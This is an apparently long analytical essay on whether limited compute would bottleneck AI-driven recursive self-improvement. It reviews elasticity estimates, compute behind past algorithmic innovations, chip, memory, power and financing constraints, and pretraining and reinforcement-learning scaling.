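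Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the equation. In the raw-compute version, K is the amount of research compute. In the frontier-experiments version, K is the number of full-sized experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it used to train models that year. As models grow, the same amount of research compute is therefore enough for fewer experiments.

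They also repeated both estimates with different subsets of the data and different methods. Each observation is one company in one year, and standard errors are in brackets:

| Data or method | Observations | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
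| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using only wage differences that follow local pay | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Labour replaces compute easily in the raw-compute version, but in the frontier-experiments version, extra labour adds almost nothing without more experiments. The model doesn't allow an elasticity below 0, but all the negative estimates are within two standard errors of 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that companies need labour and experiments in fixed proportions.

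The answer reverses because the two versions differ on which input became cheaper. One uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell steeply relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute over that period, so in this version they were using it to replace labour. The other version uses the price of an experiment at the size of the largest model, which rose because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. For example, if the price of compute halves while the largest model takes four times as much of it, an experiment at that size costs twice as much. In this version, companies spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they could not replace it with labour.

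Random noise doesn't explain the conflict between the two main estimates. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for errors in their data, the standard errors rose to 0.66 and 0.42, but one estimate was still more than two standard errors above 1 and the other more than two below.

Each version has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the raw-compute version were right, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not change the result, but doing so changes it completely. The raw-compute estimate also falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe this as qualitatively similar to the main result, although it is below the threshold of 1. An elasticity of 0.89 would hardly constrain research for a long time, because with equal weights research effort could still grow about 300-fold.

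The frontier-experiments version depends on poorer data. Whitfill and Wu had no historical record of research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption holds the number of full-sized experiments constant, so the estimate depends entirely on changes in staff numbers, wages and the cost of an experiment. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The equation explains 98% of the variation in the data, but this is little reassurance because the training compute figures appear on both sides of it.

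Even the 2024 ratio is in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs 10%. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity, but when estimates for a single year differ this much, there is little reason to believe the ratio stayed the same for a decade at four companies.

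The other data are also patchy. The staff numbers include people who do no research. Wages come from company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI up to 2018, and otherwise mostly from job advertisements and salary websites. Nearly everything in the data moved in one direction over time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of prices from the effect of growth in training runs.

### Beyond the observed range

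Even better records from the same years would not cover the conditions of full automation. Compute per employee rose over the period, but automation on a fixed stock of chips would lower compute per researcher, possibly by a factor of more than a thousand. The CES formula assumes that σ stays constant over this whole range, but no company has operated with anywhere near so little compute per researcher.

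The choice of starting point is also a problem. A commenter on Davidson's note imagines a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as capable as a typical AI company employee but thinks ten times more slowly. Using Davidson's formula, Bob could conclude that even billions of superintelligences would speed up his progress only about 30-fold. Today's companies, with thousands of faster researchers, could conclude the same about their own, much faster progress. The two conclusions cannot both be right. The ceiling on the speed-up depends on whether a company is currently short of labour or short of compute, and the commenter thought it would be an astonishing coincidence if the two were in balance, because compute has grown much faster than staff.

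A related argument moved Davidson towards an elasticity above 0.83 for raw compute. The ratio of labour to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard limit, but neither has. The argument is weaker if the scarce input is experiments close to the size of the largest models, because those models have grown and absorbed much of the extra compute.

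### How much compute past discoveries took

The two versions differ on whether researchers need larger experiments as models grow. The history of individual discoveries provides some evidence on this question.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute was used in the paper that introduced each one. Many took little compute. The 2017 paper on the Transformer, the network design used in most current language models, used about 4 × 10^19 operations and ran each model on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, often because they rearranged a calculation without changing its result, though testing them could still require many chips at once. About half of the innovations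 would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips.

However, the compute behind new innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, according to a figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). These rates imply that when training runs became ten times as large, the compute behind a typical innovation grew about 4.5-fold, which is between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. Experiments grew, perhaps because they had to, but more slowly than the models.

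Barnett counted only published successes, so the totals omit failed ideas, later tests at larger scale and innovations that companies kept secret. Researchers therefore used more compute than the totals show. If the omissions lowered every total by the same factor, they would not affect the growth rate, but larger models may well need more testing. On the other hand, the totals reflect what researchers used when compute was plentiful. With less, they could have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones earlier.

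Counting innovations can also be misleading if a few of them provide most of the gains. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. A compute limit that allowed half of all innovations might therefore allow much less than half of the progress.

### Gains that appear only at scale

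Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which innovations produced this gain, Gundlach and colleagues changed components of a small Transformer back to older designs, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance.

Most components saved less than half of the compute. They and the switch to the Transformer together made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for three things they had not tested: better training data, better ways of splitting text into units, and networks that use only some of their parts for each word. This brought the total to about 76, far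 below 22,000.

They found most of the missing gain by training LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one, and the fitted curves implied about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, even an early version of the Transformer would have been 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more text contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to 3,360-fold, which is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. The Transformer and the better rule, whose gains both depend on scale, account for 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude.

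Much of what looks like steady software progress therefore came from a few ideas whose benefit grew as companies bought more compute. For a training run of 10^16 operations, tiny by current standards, efficiency may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of Moore's law would bring in hardware.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. For a series of increasingly large Transformers that use only some of their parameters for each word, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs of the same compute grows by about 63% a year, while the advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two.

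Software progress could still continue if compute stopped growing. A company with a fixed stock of chips in 2026 already works at very large scale, so any new idea that works at that scale would bring its full benefit at once. But the company would lose the additional gains that older ideas used to bring each time training runs grew. Estimates of r from past efficiency trends include those gains, so they are too high to apply to a software intelligence explosion without a correction like the one Davidson and Houlden made.

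The calculation extrapolates over several orders of magnitude, from experiments with models of at most 29 million parameters to 2023 compute levels. A better-tuned LSTM could change the result. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the gain. The study covers only pretraining up to 2023, so it doesn't show whether later improvements in reinforcement learning depend on scale in the same way.

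Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show how scale-dependence could limit RSI. Suppose capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 then leaves capability unchanged unless training compute also grows. A company could therefore automate research perfectly and find much better algorithms, but have too few chips to benefit from them.

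But the past may be a poor guide. Researchers who expected more compute every year had reason to look for methods that work well at larger scale. With a fixed supply, they would have more reason to look for methods that make the most of smaller training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. We can't tell from the historical record how productive that search would be, because the leading companies have never had to rely on it.

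### Smaller, better and cheaper experiments

Researchers could make up for scarce compute by learning from small experiments. If a test using a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full-sized one, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their frontier-experiments version, but as a fixed multiplier, which delays the bottleneck without removing it. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

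Such predictions have a mixed record. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to very small models implied that the Transformer was 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute levels. Earlier studies had estimated 60 times and 20 to 50 times, so the small experiments gave roughly the right answer.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used small models to work out how companies should divide growing compute between larger models and more text, but they recommended too little text, partly because of quirks that matter only in small models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the rule in 2022. The two rules perform about equally well over the range that Kaplan's team tested and diverge only at larger scale. At 2023 compute levels, a company that followed the old rule would have needed 3.7 times as much compute to get the same result as with the new one. Gundlach and colleagues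 also raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones in small tests but better at full size, in which case researchers who relied on small tests would discard them.

Better research taste would also help, by making each experiment more likely to succeed. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were in some situations better than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. But if one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement, even perfect foresight would make the same chips at most ten times as productive, unless the AI also came up with better ideas to test.

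Current AI systems seem to run out of good ideas sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress had roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending on a run. Human contributors kept making progress, at roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, and their spending includes both AI labour and chips, so the test doesn't measure σ. But it suggests that more AI labour of the present quality would not yet make up for a shortage of experiments.

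The strongest reply, made in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), is that more efficient software also reduces the compute required for experiments and training runs. If software becomes twice as efficient at both training models and running them, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles effort whatever the value of σ. The bottleneck then disappears, and the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1.

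Efficiency gains can make up for scarce compute only if experiments can stay the same size in effective compute. Whitfill and Wu note that these gains also make the company's main training runs more powerful. If useful experiments have to match those runs, they have to grow too, and the number the company can run stays the same. Chan and colleagues accept this argument but think it is unclear whether experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs. Comparing Barnett's growth rate with that of training runs suggests that experiments grow less than proportionally, in which case efficiency gains would relieve part of the shortage.

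A company could also stop making its models more powerful for a while and use each efficiency gain to train and run models of the same ability with less compute, which would give it more experiments and more researchers. This is the efficiency explosion that Ord describes. The company could later use the accumulated gains for one much more powerful training run, although methods tested only on smaller models might then fail, as the 2020 rule for dividing compute did. Training and running models may also become more efficient at different rates, and if labour and experiments are strong complements, the slower of the two would limit the pace of progress.

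### Work since 2025

Research published in 2026 has not settled the value of σ. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 results inconclusive and give no new estimate.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, taken from an existing Epoch AI model of AI automation rather than from new data on AI companies. This elasticity measures how well progress on some research tasks can make up for a lack of progress on others, not how well labour can make up for scarce experiment compute. Tadepalli's simulations produce a software intelligence explosion in 49% of cases, and uncertainty about the elasticity accounts for only about 2% of the uncertainty in the outcome. But the model includes compute only for running AI researchers, so neither result shows that experiment compute is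 unimportant. If labour and experiments are strong complements, the share of cases with an explosion should be lower.

Spending shares give a rough estimate of how much extra labour currently adds to research effort. If a company divides its budget efficiently, adding 1% more of an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Doubling the number of researchers would then increase research effort by about 26%. This estimate holds only near the current mix of labour and compute. If σ is below 1, each further doubling of labour adds less than the one before.

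Companies can now also choose whether to use the same chips for AI labour or experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It evidently judged that the extra AI labour was worth more than other uses of those chips. Outsiders don't know the starting share, so they can't tell how many experiments OpenAI gave up.

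A direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, similar to the randomised compute budgets proposed in *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive, and suggest reducing the cost by using AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

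Small changes in labour may reveal little about σ, however. If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling labour alone raises effort by 33% when σ is 0.5 and by 46% when it is 2, a difference managers would probably struggle to judge. With a hundred times the labour, effort rises 2-fold when σ is 0.5 and 30-fold when it is 2. A company couldn't hire a hundred times as many people for an experiment, but it could run a hundred times as many AI agents on one team's problem while keeping that team's experiment compute fixed.

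## How fast the supply of computing power can grow

The harder it is to replace compute with research labour, the more the pace of RSI depends on how quickly companies can get more chips. The world's supply of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and the leading AI companies' own supply grew even faster because their share of the total rose. Memory now seems to be the tightest limit. New factories, power plants and data centres take years to build, so a company cannot quickly get much more compute, however much it pays.

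### Growth so far

Researchers count different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a chip that performs three times as many operations per second counts as three. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, since new chips take time to install.

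The figures for 2026 measure new sales rather than the total stock of computing power. In October, Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in the rush that followed ChatGPT. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, are still growing very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025.

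| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest language model training runs | 5x | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total compute | 4x | 2023–2025 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x | 2023–2026 |
| Record computing power at a single site | 3.3x | from August 2024 |
| World total of AI computing power sold | 3x | 2025 |
| OpenAI's data-centre power | 3x | 2023–2025 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x | to 2026 |
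| Computing power sold per quarter | 2.5x | since 2024 |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7x | 2025 |
| Computation per watt | 1.4x | long-run trend |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3x | long-run trend |

The figure for training runs has a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. The largest run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Data on closed models have been sparse since early 2025, so the list probably leaves out larger, more recent runs. Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if a company gets a larger share of the world's chips or uses more of its own for one run. Epoch AI found that the record computing power of a single data centre had doubled every seven months, which makes it easier to concentrate chips on one run.

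Forecasts of the chip supply have so far been fairly accurate or a little low. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted a world total of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will be about 135 million. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated, with a very wide range, that there would be enough chips by 2030 for a training run of about 9 × 10^29 operations. Such a run would be 1,800 times the size of Grok 4's, a increase that would take less than five years at the recent growth rate. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the raw computing power of the largest training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, and argues that this pace will end after 2028.

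### A growing share for the leading companies

OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because its chips also became more efficient, its computing power grew about fourfold a year, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. Anthropic had less, probably a little over a million, but has been catching up. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

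OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. With xAI and the main AI labs at Google and Meta included, the share was probably still less than half. Google and Meta used part of the rest for other work, such as recommending posts and videos, and Google also rented chips to cloud customers. Some probably also went to image generation and to language models from smaller developers.

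The leading companies can therefore increase their compute faster than the chip supply grows by outbidding other buyers. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Deals like this provide compute almost immediately but don't increase the world's total.

Epoch AI worked out how long AI companies could keep quadrupling their compute each year. Suppose two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. From then on, their compute can grow no faster than the total. For them to keep quadrupling it, the world would have to more than double its AI capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI dramatically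 speeds up economic growth.

### Research, training and customers

Companies publish little about how they divide their compute. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of press reports. Research and training therefore took about 60% of the total, but the figures do not separate experiments from final training runs. If experiments took 90% of research and training compute, as in the estimate for OpenAI in 2024, they would have used just over half of Anthropic's compute, though the two companies may well differ.

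AI systems that do research inside the companies are taking up more of this compute. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently doubled about once a month. Six monthly doublings make a 64-fold increase, which is broadly consistent with OpenAI's report of a 100-fold rise in the share of research compute going to internal coding. Growth at this rate has to stop soon, because a use that starts at 1% of research compute would take up 64% of it after six months.

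New chips are also becoming better suited to running agents. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, as well as on operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. The supply of AI labour can therefore grow faster than the supply of compute for experiments, even without better software.

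### Lead times

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated how long a company has to wait for more compute at different levels of investment:

| What the company needs | Company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
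| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. Longer lead times also delay investors' decisions, because investors want to see returns from one stage before paying for the next. Epoch AI calculated that on existing trends a company would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but that longer lead times would push this back to about 2035.

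OpenAI's spending on compute has not slowed yet. It planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, whereas the forecast assumed growth by a factor of 2.2 a year. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because OpenAI has been renting from cloud companies that ordered their chips and buildings earlier. The delays will matter more once the leading companies use most of the world's compute.

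### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs logic circuits to do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data, and advanced packaging to join the two. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that TSMC makes nearly all the logic circuits and that three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory. Chip output can grow only as fast as the supply of the scarcest component.

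The component that limits chip production has changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that the four largest US designers of AI chips used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded that capacity, and memory became the bottleneck. By the second half of 2025, the same four designers were using nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines.

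SK hynix expected memory supply to stay tight even in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). Memory makers have been switching capacity from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, but SK hynix had already sold nearly all of its ordinary memory for 2026 too.

Logic chips have been easier to get because AI chips used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. Fewer wafers are left to bid for as AI chips move to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process. In June 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told reporters that demand had outstripped supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

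TSMC sounded more relaxed in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), telling investors in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. But it was talking about getting factory equipment on time, and the plans may still fall short of demand. TSMC raised its capital budget for 2026 to $60–64 billion and is building 13 factories in Taiwan for leading-edge chips and packaging. It also promised another $100 billion for Arizona. In the meantime, it is converting equipment from its 5-nanometre process to make 3-nanometre chips.

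Wei said in remarks quoted by SemiWiki that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. Extra output from existing factories also takes time to become finished AI chips. In its supply estimates, Epoch AI allows 16 weeks for logic wafers and 8 weeks for memory.

Rental prices also suggest that compute is scarce. The cost of renting a chip used to fall by about 30% a year. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that in spring 2026 the cost rose by about 30% in four months. Todd argues that it could rise much further, because an H100 that rents for about $2 an hour can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could fully replace an office worker who costs $50 an hour, companies would bid up the price of chips. Higher prices would pay for more factories, but they would also make experiments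 more expensive in the years before those factories opened.

### Electricity and data centres

By late 2025, AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Computation per watt improves by about 40% a year, so if computing power triples in a year, electricity use still roughly doubles. After three more years at that rate, the data centres would need hundreds of gigawatts.

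Large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Construction times for data centres vary widely. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus, which had more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site, planned for more than 1.5 gigawatts, was expected to take four to five years. The largest sites open in stages, so a company can use the first buildings while the others are being built.

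Grid connections are valuable enough to affect where companies build. For Anthropic's expansion in the United States, the cloud company Fluidstack took space at five sites, including several from developers that already had land, permits and access to power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a large power connection with completed grid work as a scarce resource that empty land cannot replace.

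Less evidence points to electricity as the main limit now than to memory. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Rental prices don't show whether chips or powered buildings are scarcer, because the price of renting a chip covers both, and a shortage of either would raise it. But buyers are paying for new memory production lines, which they would have little reason to do if buildings and electricity were clearly scarcer than chips.

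### Finance

A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost as high as $50 billion. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, the extra capacity would cost roughly $400–500 billion.

The largest cloud companies have paid for much of the expansion from their profits. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their capital spending at nearly $700 billion for the year, and noted that this still fell short of demand for compute. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to cover the difference.

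Lenders have so far been willing to finance more computing power. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. About $35 billion was for TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the lenders' losses. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt, which has this guarantee, and 8.5% on $4.5 billion without it. Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

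The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is the primary bottleneck. It cites a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would require nearly $7 trillion. The two views partly concern different periods, since lenders who can provide $50 billion for one company this year may be unable to provide trillions by the end of the decade.

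If investors lost confidence, the growth of running compute would slow only a year or more later. Falling share prices would make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, and might make lenders and guarantors more careful. This would affect new contracts first, because signed leases and orders would remain in force.

Computing power would keep growing even if spending on chips stopped growing. If total computing power triples in a year, two-thirds of it comes from chips added that year. If spending then stays flat while chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the total grows about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second, ignoring chips that companies retire.

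### Permits and local consent

New sites also need permits. US federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects them to delay new chip factories less in the current political climate. Companies can also start applying for permits before they have raised the money to build.

A developer that loses one site to local opposition can look for another. The delay depends on how long it takes to get land, permits and a grid connection elsewhere, and could be short if the developer is already preparing several sites. Opposition would limit construction much more if it spread to whole states, or to the places that still have spare electricity.

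### AI that designs and builds chips

RSI could itself relieve the shortage of compute, through the chip technology loop and the chip production loop. Forethought made rough estimates for each loop:

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth, in factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 6 |
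| Chip production | Years, to build factories | 80% | 5 |

In the chip technology loop, a better design has no effect until factories have made enough of the new chips to matter compared with those already installed. Forethought's estimate of a delay of many months is realistic for a new chip that uses an existing manufacturing process, but TSMC says it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high-volume production. Its next major process, A14, is due in 2028 and will make chips 10–15% faster at the same power, or cut their power use by 25–30% at the same speed. AI might shorten the research, but it would still have to test ideas on physical wafers and wait for the equipment.

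Forethought expects chip technology to improve about 100-fold within the current approach, and about a million-fold in total as chips approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. At the recent improvement of 40% a year in computation per watt, the 100-fold gain would take about 14 years and the million-fold gain about 41. Recursive self-improvement would have to speed up hardware research many times over for these gains to matter within a few years.

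Forethought considers acceleration most likely in the chip production loop because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, unless raw materials run short. Any improvement in their design adds to that growth. Forethought estimates that production could grow 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and a further billion-fold using all the energy of the sun. But each cycle would take years at first, because robots would have to build new factories before they could make more chips.

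The two chip loops therefore matter most if the software loop slows down. Forethought estimates a 75% chance that progress would accelerate with the software and chip technology loops together, and a 90% chance with all three loops, leaving aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. In one of its scenarios, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows. Progress speeds up again later as AI improves chips and builds factories, so limited compute delays superintelligence but doesn't prevent it.

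### If compute grows more slowly

Suppose a company's compute has been growing 4-fold a year and its software efficiency 3-fold, so that its effective compute grows 12-fold. If compute growth falls to 2-fold, effective compute grows only 6-fold. To restore 12-fold growth, software efficiency would have to grow 6-fold a year. It would have to double every 4.6 months instead of every 7.6, which is about 1.6 times as fast.

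| Growth in compute per year | Growth in effective compute, with software at 3x | Software growth needed to keep effective compute at 12x | Speed of software progress needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 12x | 3x | 1 |
| 2.5x | 7.5x | 4.8x | 1.4 |
| 2x | 6x | 6x | 1.6 |
| 1x (no growth) | 3x | 12x | 2.3 |

If software progress didn't speed up, a company whose compute growth had fallen to 2-fold a year would need about four years and two months to make the progress that used to take three years. That delay is noticeable but much smaller than the difference between a software loop that accelerates and one that fades.

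The calculation treats compute and software as independent, so it probably underestimates the delay. With less new compute, researchers can run fewer experiments, and older ideas whose benefits grow with scale bring smaller gains. Software progress might therefore slow down, although it would need to speed up to offset the slower growth in compute.

How much work chips can do depends on software as well as on the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that such gains could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Sales figures and power capacity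 can't test that claim, because it depends on how much software can improve on chips already installed.

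## Training curves: what more pretraining and reinforcement learning have bought

More chips help RSI only to the extent that training can turn them into better models. Pretraining improves models predictably, but each further gain requires multiplying the compute. RL has added large gains since 2024, at first with only a small share of the compute, but it becomes much more expensive as that share grows. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, which fell several times faster in 2026 than in previous years. Most of that acceleration probably came from a delay in scaling up pretraining, and a smaller part, if any, from AI speeding up the research.

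### Pretraining and the power law

Pretraining loss, the error in predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word), falls with compute roughly along a curve known as a scaling law:

L(C) = E + k·C^(−α)

L is the loss after training with compute C. E is the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The constant k sets the scale of the rest, and the exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly the rest shrinks. The formula assumes that the company divides its compute well between a larger model and more text. The 2022 fit by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who corrected the rule for doing this, implies an α of about 0.15. At that value, every hundredfold increase in compute halves the removable part of the loss:

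| Compute | Removable loss that remains | Gain from the latest hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 100% | |
| 100x | 50% | 50 points |
| 10,000x | 25% | 25 points |
| 1,000,000x | 12.5% | 12.5 points |

A common explanation is that a model learns the frequent patterns in text easily and early. It then needs more text to encounter the many rarer patterns that remain, and more parameters to store them.

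If training compute grows fivefold a year, about the recent rate for the largest runs, the removable loss shrinks by about 21% a year, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. C can also stand for effective compute, so better software lowers the loss too. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a recipe that matches the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computation, for roughly $0.5 million. At an α of 0.15, fifty times the compute would remove 44% of the removable loss. Magic is a start-up with far fewer chips than the leading companies, so its result is some evidence that useful pretraining research does not always need the largest experiments.

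Loss is predictable enough that companies plan around it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Predicting success at a particular job from loss is harder. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) proposes three ways to predict how often a model will solve mathematics and programming problems from the results of models trained with less compute. One uses compute, another uses the size of the model and the amount of text, and the third uses the probability that the model gives to correct reference solutions, which is close to measuring loss on the text that matters for the job.

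### Attempt, check, reward, update

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical RL set-up, in which some chips run the model and others update its weights. In each round, the model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

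The training software then subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so a successful attempt counts as +0.75 and a failed one as −0.25. The update makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. The software immediately sends the new weights to the chips that run the model, which continue generating attempts.

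If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Khatri and colleagues leave such problems out of the update and stop sampling problems that the model has mastered.

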